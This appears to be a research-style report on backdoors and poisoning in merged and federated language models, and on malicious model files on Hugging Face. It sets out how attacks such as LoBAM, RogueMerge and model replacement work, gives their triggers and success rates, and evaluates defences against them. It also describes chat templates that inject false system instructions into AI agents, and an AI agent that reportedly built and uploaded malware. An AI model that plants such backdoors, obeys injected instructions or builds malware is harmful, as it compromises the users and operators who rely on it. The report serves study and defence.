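LoBAM compensates by enlarging the malicious part of the change. In the previous section's example, clean fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.6 and the backdoor raised it by a further 0.3. LoBAM enlarges only the 0.3. The idea draws on *LoRA-as-an-Attack*, an earlier study of malicious adapters that people share and download. According to Yin and colleagues, that study found that malicious behaviour and useful skills depend largely on different layers of the model. When Yin and colleagues enlarged all the attacker's weights instead of only the malicious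 part, the attack's success rate fell below 1 percent.

The table gives on-task success rates, in percent, for a merge in which the attacker supplied the CIFAR100 model and used only LoRA.

| Attack | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| BadMerging | 53.8 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 36.0 |
| LoBAM | 98.7 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 74.5 |

With two other combinations of tasks, and in off-task attacks, LoBAM succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time under the first three methods and 71 to 90 percent under AdaMerging. These lower rates are not a good reason to choose AdaMerging for safety, because LoBAM succeeded against it more than 97 percent of the time when the researchers switched to smaller image models, and more than 98 percent when the honest contributors also trained with LoRA.

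That last experiment most closely resembles combining several adapters downloaded from a hub. LoBAM's attacker uploads a complete model, but the merging arithmetic is the same for adapters. Yin and colleagues note that people who customise image generators routinely combine shared models. However, they tested only classifiers, and changing a classifier's output is much simpler than making a generator draw something specific.

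An all-adapter merge may also make this attack easier to spot. Yin and colleagues limit the enlargement so that the malicious model stays about as far from the base model as an honest, fully fine-tuned one, which was about 62 units away. But ordinary adapter training moved weights by fewer than 10 units in their tests, and the enlarged models they measured were at least 35 units away. An enlarged model would therefore probably stand out among adapters, although the researchers don't report that comparison.

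### From labels to sentences

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, tested backdoors in merged language models based on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. In the main experiments, they merged three fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The attacker supplied the version that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The other two judged whether a sentence answered a question and whether a tweet was hateful. The attacker wanted the merged model to output the word "merging" instead of its answer whenever the input contained the rare letter pair "MG".

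On Llama-3-8B, the attack worked between 91.8 and 100 percent of the time on all three jobs. The researchers tried task arithmetic, DARE and two more methods that thin out the task vectors before combining them, DELLA and Model Breadcrumbs. They also report success rates above 90 percent for the other two base models. Under task arithmetic, accuracy on the attacker's own job fell from 77.8 to 74.4 percent, which a careful tester might notice, while the other two jobs lost at most one point.

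The backdoor works across tasks because the attacker derives it from several unrelated datasets, none of which has to match the merged models' tasks. Attacks succeeded about 87 percent of the time with one such dataset and every time with four.

Lowering the coefficient of the attacker's model weakened the backdoor, but it also weakened the useful skill the model contributed. At a coefficient of 0.2, below the equal share of one third, the attack still succeeded at a high rate. A coefficient low enough to disable the backdoor would have left the merging party with little benefit from including the model.

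The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the kind of trigger. Under task arithmetic, the rare word worked every time, a whole sentence about 87 percent of the time, an unusual grammatical structure about 78 percent, and odd characters only 53 to 56 percent. Yuan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the trigger, so an attacker might do better with the less conspicuous triggers.

Attacks made for image models did badly here. BadNets' success rate fell from 100 percent before merging to zero afterward. BadMerging didn't work even before merging, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the attack relying on an image encoder's features. LoBAM could reach 100 percent, but only with so much enlargement that the attacker's model had zero accuracy on its own task.

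These are still easy targets for an attacker, because the normal answers are short labels and the malicious answer is always the same word. Most people use language models to write longer text, where an attack has more chances to fail.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If merging leaves each token with a 90 percent chance of being correct, an attacker's ten-token string appears in full only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the time. A classifier with the same 90 percent chance has to get only one choice right. It also chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a small shift in the weights often leaves its answer unchanged.

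In *RogueMerge*, Zhang and colleagues describe two further difficulties for the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the other contributors or the merging coefficients, and an attack such as jailbreaking has to work on prompts the attacker has never seen.

They also retested Merge Hijacking on Llama-3-8B under their own conditions, and its backdoor succeeded zero percent of the time under every merging method in the main comparison. Yuan and colleagues had reported success rates above 90 percent for the same base model.

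The difference in results probably comes partly from the tests. *RogueMerge* required a complete web address as the malicious output, while Yuan and colleagues required one word. Its honest contributors each trained on 20,000 examples instead of 500, so their changes to the weights were probably larger. Their tasks were also more varied, and included mathematics and medical questions. Some of the difference may also come from the researchers, because each team built its own attack with care but may not have adapted its rivals' attacks as well as possible for comparison. The same caution applies to Yuan and colleagues' results for BadMerging and LoBAM. A success rate from any of these papers describes an attack in one set-up, and it can fall to zero in another.

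### Four threats in merged language models

In RogueMerge, the attacker prepares the contribution for a range of possible merging coefficients, for the most damaging interference that other contributors might cause, up to a limit, and for variations in prompt wording. A contribution trained only on examples of the attack extracted hidden system prompts 10 percent of the time after a merge. Preparing for uncertain coefficients and interference raised that to 63 percent, and also preparing for varied prompts raised it to 78 percent.

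Honest contributors' changes do little to weaken a backdoor during merging because they mostly point in directions unrelated to it. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of −0.01 between backdoor vectors and honest task vectors, and 0.006 for jailbreaking. A contributor who fine-tunes a model on medical questions has no reason to change the weights in a way that would cancel a backdoor.

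The experiments cover more than 170 merged language models and six merging algorithms. They usually combine four versions of Llama-3-8B, one each for following instructions, mathematics, multiple languages and medical questions. The attacker supplies the instruction-following version. It may carry a backdoor that makes the merged model output the attacker's web address when the prompt contains the trigger "GoodMagic", or it may make the merged model more vulnerable to jailbreaking or to system prompt extraction, the theft of the operator's confidential instructions. The fourth threat is prompt injection, in which the model obeys an instruction inserted into the text instead of the original request.

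The table gives success rates, in percent, averaged over task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM, a method that uses the model's internal activations to guide the merge. In each cell, the first number is for prompts similar to those the attacker prepared with, and the second is for prompts from other sources.

| Threat | No attacker | Best older attack | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
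| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 43.3 / 44.4 | 48.3 / 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2.0 / 27.0 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8.0 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 78.0 / 78.9 |

The backdoor result is the clearest. Clean merges never produced the attacker's web address, but with RogueMerge the attack succeeded at least 99 percent of the time under all four methods.

According to the paper's summary, jailbreaking success rates rise from 20 to 80 percent, but those figures cover only prompts similar to the attacker's. On prompts from other sources, including more elaborate ones written by real users, a merged model with no attacker involved already complied 27 percent of the time. The best older attack raised that to 53.5 percent, and RogueMerge exceeded the older attack by 15 points. These results are still worrying because the merge in this test included a fifth model trained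 for safety, and the attack largely overrode it. An automated classifier, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was harmful.

On prompt injection, the attack barely improved on older ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that Llama-3-8B often attempts the injected task but gets it wrong, which counts as a failed attack. Results on the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B give this some support, since the success rate rose to 57 percent on familiar prompts and 56.5 percent on others. But the clean merge was also more vulnerable than with Llama, at 34 and 43.5 percent, so much of the vulnerability does not come from the attack.

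The merging method mattered most for jailbreaking. On prompts like the attacker's, success ranged from 92 percent under TIES to 54 percent under DELLA, which tends to discard smaller changes and so probably discards part of the attack. Over all prompts, jailbreaking success also fell as the number of contributors grew, from 88 percent in the smallest merges to 63.8 percent with five task models.

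Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient only between 0.25 and 0.4 in their main test of its effect. They argue that people seldom use a value as low as 0.1, because each contributor then adds too little. That is fair for a merge of different skills, but someone who averages ten models for the same job gives each a coefficient of 0.1. The paper's results don't establish whether RogueMerge would work in such a merge.

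The attack also worked on newer models. The backdoor succeeded 79.2 percent of the time on Qwen3 and 100 percent on Granite 3.3-8B, and jailbreaking succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both. A single contribution could combine a backdoor with jailbreaking while losing less than 5 percent of its effect.

### How closely the experiments resemble real merges

The attacker in these studies knows which base model the victim uses. This assumption is easy to meet on a public hub, since most merging recipes start from a few well-known models and the model card names them. An attacker might still prepare for the wrong version, so Zhang and colleagues tested RogueMerge by targeting the original Llama 3 and merging the result with models fine-tuned from a further pre-trained version. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.3 to 84.3 percent, while jailbreaking stayed at around 70 percent. A slightly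 different base therefore doesn't prevent these attacks, though a file made for an unrelated model would still be useless, like most of the adapters in *Audit Before You Merge*.

A malicious model also has to perform well enough for someone to want to merge it. RogueMerge's contributions scored between 221 and 234 percent of the base model's score on their advertised task, compared with 226 percent for an honest contribution. The merged models scored slightly higher with the attacker's contribution than without it, probably because the attacker had trained it with merging in mind. LoBAM's backdoored contribution, retested on the same task, scored only 71 percent of the base model's score. Anyone who ran even a basic test would have rejected it before its backdoor could reach a merged model.

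But quality only makes a model eligible for merging. Every success rate in these papers was measured on merges that already included the attacker's model, and none of the experiments measures how often a stranger's upload is chosen for a merge. If one merge in 500 used the attacker's model and the attack worked 99 percent of the time, it would compromise about 0.2 percent of merges. Those odds would be poor for reaching a specific victim, but they might be good enough for an attacker who would accept any victim, since publishing a model takes little effort. A dishonest partner in a joint project avoids this problem because the others have already agreed to use its model.

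The attacker then has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. This looks hardest for images. BadMerging's on-task patch covers 1 percent of a 224 × 224 pixel image, about 22 pixels on each side, and Zhang and colleagues inserted it digitally at a fixed position. A sticker on a real road sign would appear at different sizes and angles and in different light, so the success rate for the stop sign is weak evidence of what would happen on a road. An attacker who can upload image files directly avoids this problem.

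Text triggers are much easier to deliver. Anyone who files a claim with the Dutch insurance company could write "GoodMagic" in the damage description, and a backdoored model would then show the attacker's web address to whoever read its answer. Jailbreaking and system prompt extraction need no secret word in their basic form, so they are easy to exploit but also easier for the merging party to discover by testing.

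Most merges in these studies combine models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The main exception is in *Merge Hijacking*, where Yuan and colleagues merged their malicious model with two published mathematics models that others had built on Llama 3.1-8B, one of them from NVIDIA. They report that the backdoor still worked, as it did in another test with a public coding model. These experiments show that an attacker need not influence how the other contributors train their models, though the researchers still chose the models and did the merging.

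The evidence that this threat is practical comes from experiments like these and from how people merge models, rather than from a detected attack. The Japanese mathematics model cited in *RogueMerge* shows that developers do merge strangers' work, but Zhang and colleagues don't allege that any of it was malicious, and OWASP's poisoned-adapter scenario includes no actual case either. A small number of known incidents would be weak reassurance, because a backdoor of this kind leaves ordinary accuracy intact and its owner has good reason to use it rarely.

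## Joint training in rounds

A contributor to a merge sends in one model and has no further part in the process. In federated learning, which the Dutch insurance company uses with its two partners, every participant contributes again in each round. A participant's update is its new weights minus the weights it received from the central server, which combines the updates into a new shared model:

new shared model = current shared model + sum of (coefficient × update)

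Joint training in rounds uses the merging formula with the current model in place of the base model, and each update is a task vector from a short stretch of training. Partners who train a large language model together usually exchange only adapters. Some projects have no server, so each participant sends its weights to a few others, called its neighbours, and averages the weights it receives with its own.

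| | Single merge | Federated learning | Training without a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | One | Tens to thousands | Tens to thousands |
| Who can inspect a contribution | The merging party | The server, unless encryption hides it | The sender's neighbours |
| What an attacker can observe | The finished model, if someone publishes it | The shared model in each round | The neighbours' models in each round |
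| Chances to attack | One | Every round the attacker joins | Every round |

Repeated rounds also help the defender, because honest training can overwrite a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade this way. A server can also track each participant's behavior over time, but *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) argues that this fails when participants are phones or other devices that join only occasionally.

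### One participant in one round

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker might need only one round to plant a backdoor. They trained an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of them chosen at random each round, and a next-word predictor with 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. The backdoors worked without a patch or code word added to the input. One made the classifier label green cars as birds, and another made the predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

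Training on poisoned examples alone did not work in a single round because the attacker's update was diluted. The coefficient in both experiments was 1/100, so an attacker's change of +0.3 to a weight added only 0.003 to the shared model. The attacker therefore multiplied the whole update by 100. Late in training, the honest updates nearly cancel out, so the new shared model was almost exactly the attacker's model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this technique model replacement.

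The backdoor worked almost every time immediately after it was inserted and then faded, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Even a fairly weak word backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors inserted near the end of training lasted much longer than those inserted at the start, which large honest updates soon overwrote.

An attacker with several participants could repeat the attack. On images, an attacker who controlled 1 percent of participants did as well as one who controlled 20 percent but only poisoned their data. For word prediction, about eight users were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50 percent. Poisoning data alone took far more users to get the same result, though the paper gives two different figures, 400 in its introduction and about 2,000 (2.5 percent) in its results.

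These models were tiny by current standards, and an update 100 times its proper size should be easy to spot. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* describes model replacement as less realistic in practice than slow, repeated poisoning. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also succeeded with updates they had trained to look normal to particular detectors, so a server can't rely on size alone.

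### Four rules for combining updates

A server can replace plain averaging with a rule that limits what one participant can do. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of updates.

- Norm clipping limits the length of an update Δ, written ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server multiplies each update by min(1, *S*/‖Δ‖), where *S* is the limit, and then averages. An update that is too long shrinks to length *S* but keeps its direction. A merging party can clip task vectors in the same way.
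- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately: median(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).
- The trimmed mean drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest values for each weight and averages the rest. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, it is (*x*ₖ₊₁ + … + *x*ₙ₋ₖ)/(*n* − 2*k*).
- Krum selects one whole update. The server chooses a number *f* of attackers to tolerate. For each update, it adds up the distances ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖ to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates, and it picks the update with the lowest total.

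Suppose five participants send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −6 for a model with a single weight.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.0 / 5 | −0.4 |
| Mean after clipping at 1.5 | −6 becomes −1.5, and 2.5 / 5 | 0.5 |
| Median | Middle of −6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 1 | (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 | 0.97 |
| Krum, *f* = 1 | Totals: 0.1 for each 1.0, 0.2 for 0.9 and 1.1, 13.9 for −6 | 1.0 |

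With the plain mean, one participant reverses the direction the other four agree on. Clipping restores the direction but halves the change. The −6 barely affects the results of the other three rules.

### Honest outliers and attackers who blend in

The −6 may come from an honest participant. If the fifth participant is the only insurer that covers houseboats, its records may produce a change that no other participant's records would, and the rules still discard or shrink it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that switching from the mean to the median, with no attacker present, lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent.

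Attackers can keep their updates within the normal range. Suppose three honest participants send 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, which average 1.0, and two attackers both send 0.8. The median is now 0.8, the trimmed mean is 0.87, and Krum picks 0.8 because the attackers' updates are identical. Clipping at 1.5 changes nothing. The shift is small, but the attackers can repeat it every round, and honest participants have no examples containing the trigger to counteract the shift.

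Krum can even make an attack easier. In an experiment with 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were widely scattered. When a tiny group of attackers submitted models close to the current shared model, Krum was very likely to select one of them, and that model then replaced the shared model without any averaging. Clipping combined with random noise worked better, but some backdoors still worked well when attackers made up 5 percent of a round's participants, and settings strict enough to stop them also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

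Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, use the similarity between attackers' updates to filter them out. The team fine-tuned three language models of about seven billion weights over 20 rounds with ten participants, up to four of them malicious. The attackers' updates resembled each other more than honest ones did, because the attackers all trained for the same backdoor. FedGraph links any two updates whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, describes each participant by its position in the resulting network, and leaves out participants that don't fit the main group.

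In a test with four attackers, FedGraph caught 95.5 percent of malicious updates and rejected 2.3 percent of honest ones. Two older defences, FLAME and FreqFed, caught 16 and 23 percent, and each rejected about half of the honest updates. Using either was worse than using no defence, because it raised the attackers' share of the accepted updates from 40 percent to slightly more than 50.

According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph keeps attack success below 10 percent, but the detailed results include rates of up to 21 percent for jailbreaking and 18 percent for forced refusals. The models also wrote badly. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 353 with FedGraph and above 100,000 with plain averaging and the two older defences. Guessing at random from Llama 2's vocabulary would give about 32,000. The attack success rates might differ in a model good enough to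 release. The method also relies on colluding attackers resembling one another, so it lacks that signal when an attacker works alone.

### Honest participants with poisoned data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without joining the training, by publishing poisoned examples that honest participants then collect. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) tests this with ten participants who fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions. When 10 percent of everyone's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked between 92.8 and 99.5 percent of the time. With 2 percent, it still worked more than 70 percent of the time. One version used the ordinary word "Firstly" as the trigger.

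Dilution still protects the model when few participants have poisoned data. The backdoor succeeded less than 1 percent of the time when one participant in ten had poisoned examples, but more than 60 percent of the time when four in ten did. The defences Krum and FreqFed kept the rate close to zero when fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed beyond that. The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" in this setting, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

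FreqFed did far better in this study than in Chen and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave all participants similar data, so the affected updates stood out. Krum also did better than in 2018, when the attackers designed their updates so that Krum would select them, which honest participants with poisoned data don't do.

### Training without a server

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants who each exchanged adapters with three neighbours for 24 rounds. One participant was an attacker whose adapter made the model refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Honest participants absorbed part of the backdoor and passed it on to their own neighbours. By the end, the models of the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 48 to 63 percent of requests containing the word,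 depending on the model and data, and the worst-affected honest participant's model refused 78 percent.

So a lone attacker's backdoor does not necessarily fade if the attacker takes part in every round. For about the first ten rounds, the refusal rate stayed close to that of a run without an attacker, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have found little then.

Three neighbours are too few to establish what a normal adapter looks like. AlignIns, a detector that compares the signs and directions of the weights, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. Chorus, a method by Biswas and colleagues, tests behaviour instead. Each participant prompts a neighbour's adapter with an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it. A second test tries to draw out a memorised refusal and compares the response with that of the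 participant's own adapter. Participants who received the same adapter pool their results.

Chorus caught every malicious adapter in the main experiments and rejected at most 4.7 percent of honest ones, but the extra computation made training take three to four times as long. Chorus also needs most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, and its tests check specifically for refusals.

Other projects split the model itself, so that each participant holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided a Llama model with one billion weights into four parts and gave the second to an attacker, who saw neither the prompts nor the answers as text. Adding the trigger word to harmful requests reduced the share of safe replies from 80 to 6 percent.

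Repetition also helped this attack survive safety training. When the attacker added the malicious change in small portions during training, the backdoor still worked about 60 percent of the time after a final round of safety training, which removed the backdoor if the attacker had added the change all at the start. None of the four combination rules would help, because nobody else supplies a version of the attacker's layers to compare or average with. Ersoy and colleagues did not test a defence.

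### Privacy against inspection

The insurers chose federated learning because they are not allowed to share claims records. But OWASP warns that a dishonest central party can extract training data by comparing the weights it sent out with those that came back. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server did this with a fifth of the participants' updates and used the reconstructed data to plant a backdoor. The backdoored models answered ordinary questions almost as well as clean ones.

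Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, protects participants from such a server. In the five-update example, the server would learn that the total is −2.0, but five honest updates of −0.4 would give the same total. It could not compute a median, a trimmed mean or Krum's distances. It also could not clip individual updates itself, and an attacker could ignore a request to clip before sending. If a backdoor were found later, the server could not trace it to anyone. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues called adding anomaly detection to the protocol "a difficult open problem".

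Participants can instead hide their records by adding noise to their updates, which OWASP recommends. Noise can also disable a backdoor, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the amount that reduced attack success to zero also made the model write gibberish.

Comparing groups instead of individuals may be a partial solution. *Model Multiplicity* proposes training several small models on overlapping subsets of participants and looking for disagreement between the models. In principle, a server could do this while seeing only each group's total. But small groups give little privacy. Any of the three insurers could subtract its own update from the total to get the sum of the other two, and in a group of two it would get its partner's exact update.

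A few companies bound by contract can probably let a server they all trust inspect their updates and agree on how long it keeps them. The developer of an app that trains on a million strangers' phones has no such agreement and less reason to assume that everyone is honest.

### Checking that participants did the work

Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that existing federated systems did not check whether a participant had trained as instructed. Checking is easiest when participants exchange text. In decentralised reinforcement learning, they share written answers to problems, and each trains its own model to favour the answers that score well.

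In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) let one of four participants submit poisoned answers. The answers scored well because their final results were correct, but they also contained material the attacker had added. Because the score applies to the whole answer, the honest participants' models learned the added material too. They repeated an arbitrary phrase almost every time within 40 training steps, wrote that 2 + 2 = 5 about 90 percent of the time, and loaded the attacker's software library in more than half of their programs.

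One check tests whether an answer could have come from the shared model. A participant runs the answer through its own copy and rejects it if any token falls outside the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the library but not the false sum, since "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also missed needlessly long answers, because the attacker had generated those with the shared model. A separate judge model also stopped the phrase and the library, and with it honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but it rejected a quarter of the good solutions from honest models.

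A stricter check would be to reproduce answers exactly. If all participants have identical weights, software that gives bit-for-bit identical results, and a public random seed, anyone can regenerate an answer and compare it token by token. Blagoev and colleagues describe this check but did not build it. The project would also have to assign the seeds, or a participant could try many and report only the answer it liked.

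To repeat a training update, a checker needs the random seed and the same examples in the same order. For the insurers, those examples are claims records they are not allowed to share. Even a perfect check would show only that the computation was correct. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every participant trained exactly as instructed, and the shared model still learned the backdoor.

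## Model files that run code when loaded

A merging party's software has to load a contributor's file before it can subtract the base model's weights from the contributor's. Any program instructions in the file may run at that point, before anyone has tested the model or chosen a coefficient. This attack is much easier than planting a backdoor that survives merging, because the file doesn't have to contain a model that performs well or shares a base model with the others, or even contain weights. The file doesn't have to be merged, because the merging party also loads the candidates it rejects. Most of the adapters in *Audit Before You Merge* were unusable, so a team searching the same way would open far more files from strangers than it merged.

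The instructions run with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. On the Dutch company's shared server, that would give them access to the claims records, the other contributors' checkpoints and any access tokens stored there.

### Pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file and restoring them. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order. Most only do things like create a list or put a number in it. But some objects can be rebuilt only by calling a function, so the format also lets a file specify a function and its inputs. Ordinary pickle loading doesn't limit this to functions that build objects, so a file can also specify one that runs a system command.

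This matters for merging because PyTorch's traditional checkpoint format is essentially a compressed pickle file, as Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only the instructions it needs to rebuild weights and a few other harmless objects. Users can turn that protection off, and older versions don't apply it by default.

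A malicious pickle file can pose as a model without containing one. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that claimed to hold a language model but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days. The smallest real Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights and takes up roughly a gigabyte at two bytes per weight, so anyone who checked the file size could have spotted the fake.

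### What safetensors removes and leaves in place

The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them, so the file has no place for instructions. A header lists each table's name, number type, shape and position, and the tables follow. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) points out that the loader also rejects any file that the listed tables don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. Anyone merging models who accepts only safetensors files avoids the pickle problem, although the bot that converts older files on Hugging Face has its own risks.

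However, the weights file is only one part of a model repository:

| Part of the repository | Possible harm | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickled weights | Runs code when someone loads the file | Yes |
| Custom model code | Runs code when someone loads the model and allows it | No |
| Chat template | Adds hidden text to conversations, or runs code on a poorly protected server | No |
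| Model card | Persuades a user to run a script | No |
| Values of the weights | Produce a backdoor or weaken safety training | No |

Model weights are useless without a program that specifies how to calculate with them. Libraries such as Transformers, for text models, and Diffusers, for image, video and audio models, include these programs for common designs. A model with an unusual design may need its own Python file, which the repository's configuration file identifies. The libraries are supposed to run this custom code only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. A user who sets it without reading the code is running a stranger's program, whatever format the weights are in.

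A chat template is a small program written in a template language called Jinja. It joins the messages of a conversation into the single continuous text that a language model reads, and marks who wrote each message. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Repositories with safetensors or pickle weights usually keep it in a separate file.

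A malicious template can contain code meant to run commands on the computer. Transformers uses a restricted version of Jinja to prevent this. Programs such as llama.cpp process templates without Python, so an attacker can't use a template to reach it. A server that uses plain Jinja has neither protection.

A template can also do harm without running commands, by adding text to the conversation that the user never sees. Pillar Security demonstrated this with GGUF files in July 2025. If the template adds the text only when a message contains a certain phrase, the model has a backdoor even though its weights are unchanged. A merging party that copies a contributor's template into the finished model passes on the backdoor at full strength, since no merging coefficient applies to it. But a reviewer can read a template, or compare it with the one from the base model's developer, so this kind of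 backdoor is far easier to find than one in the weights.

### The Diffusers flaws

On July 27, 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described how a repository could run code through Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month, even when the user had not set `trust_remote_code`. Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first fetched the configuration file and stopped if the repository called for custom code that the user had not allowed. It then worked out again which code to load, without repeating the check. Security engineers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use", meaning that a program approves one thing and then uses another.

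The flaws have three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The severity scores are out of 10.

| Entry | Severity | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two stages looked for custom code in different ways. If the user named no custom code, the second stage still ran a file called `None.py`, which the check ignored. |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The two stages made separate requests to the hub, so the repository's owner could change the configuration in between. |
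| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check did not cover code from a second repository. It did not run at all when the user loaded a model from a local folder. |

The second flaw was the hardest to exploit, because the gap between the requests lasted only about 0.3 seconds. If 10,000 people a day download a repository for the first time, an average of 10,000 × 0.3 / 86,400, or about 0.035, are between the two requests at any moment. An attacker who changed the repository at random moments would therefore catch about one person in every 29 attempts. The flaw was a poor way to attack a particular company, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could eventually catch someone. Users who already had all the files on their machines were not exposed.

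Version 0.38.0 fixes all three by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani say Hugging Face released it on April 30, 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives May 1. Users had nearly three months to update before the full details came out. Zaban and Shani don't report any attacks that used the flaws. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers recommend that users who can't update check local model folders for unexpected Python files.

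Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers that affects users who have already allowed custom code. If the repository's owner replaces that code while the model is loading, the library can fetch and run the new version with only a printed warning. Users can avoid this by pinning the revision, which means requesting one exact version of the repository by its identifier. Pinning doesn't help if that version was already malicious.

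### Malicious repositories on Hugging Face

In May 2026, attackers used a model card to get people to run malicious code. The security firm HiddenLayer identified the repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, on May 7. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the card copied the one for OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word, but told users to run a script. Loading the weights alone would not have started the script. On Windows, it downloaded a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

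The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Many developers pick models by popularity, and they would have had good reason to trust the fake. The number of real victims is unknown. Hugging Face had removed the repository by May 8, when HiddenLayer last updated its report. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, one of them presented as a merged model.

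In November, Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by November 27. The report's title describes these downloads as "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the download count is not a count of people.

Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, contained a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models never reads. The program was made for spying on and controlling a computer. On November 26, days after uploading the models, the account changed their chat templates so that every answer would begin with a command that would extract and start the hidden program if a user ran the command. The other three models came from an account called timdedid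 and targeted AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the agent obeyed and had permission to run commands.

Accounts of when the models disappeared seem to conflict because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five online on November 27. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a query of the hub on November 29 found all five disabled, so Hugging Face must have acted between the two checks. One of the timdedid files was still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads.

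A more important disagreement is over whether the Mir2k files were clean at first. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, an article by 黃 on the Hong Kong news site HK01, says they were. According to Düzgün's own report, only the templates were clean, and the hidden program was there from the start. People who downloaded the models before November 26 therefore still have it on their disks, though without the template that prompts them to run it.

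The third case, which the security company JFrog published on November 24, did involve code that could run during loading. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's report. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models, but has not identified the person directing the agent.

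The first model was disguised as a version of Llama and combined custom code, malicious pickles and a template designed to escape Jinja's restrictions. It was built to steal passwords and access keys from servers that run AI models. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own API key and database password. About five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and relied on custom code, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

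Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data stolen from real victims. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers would have blocked the pickles and the template under their default settings, but would not have protected a user who had set `trust_remote_code`.

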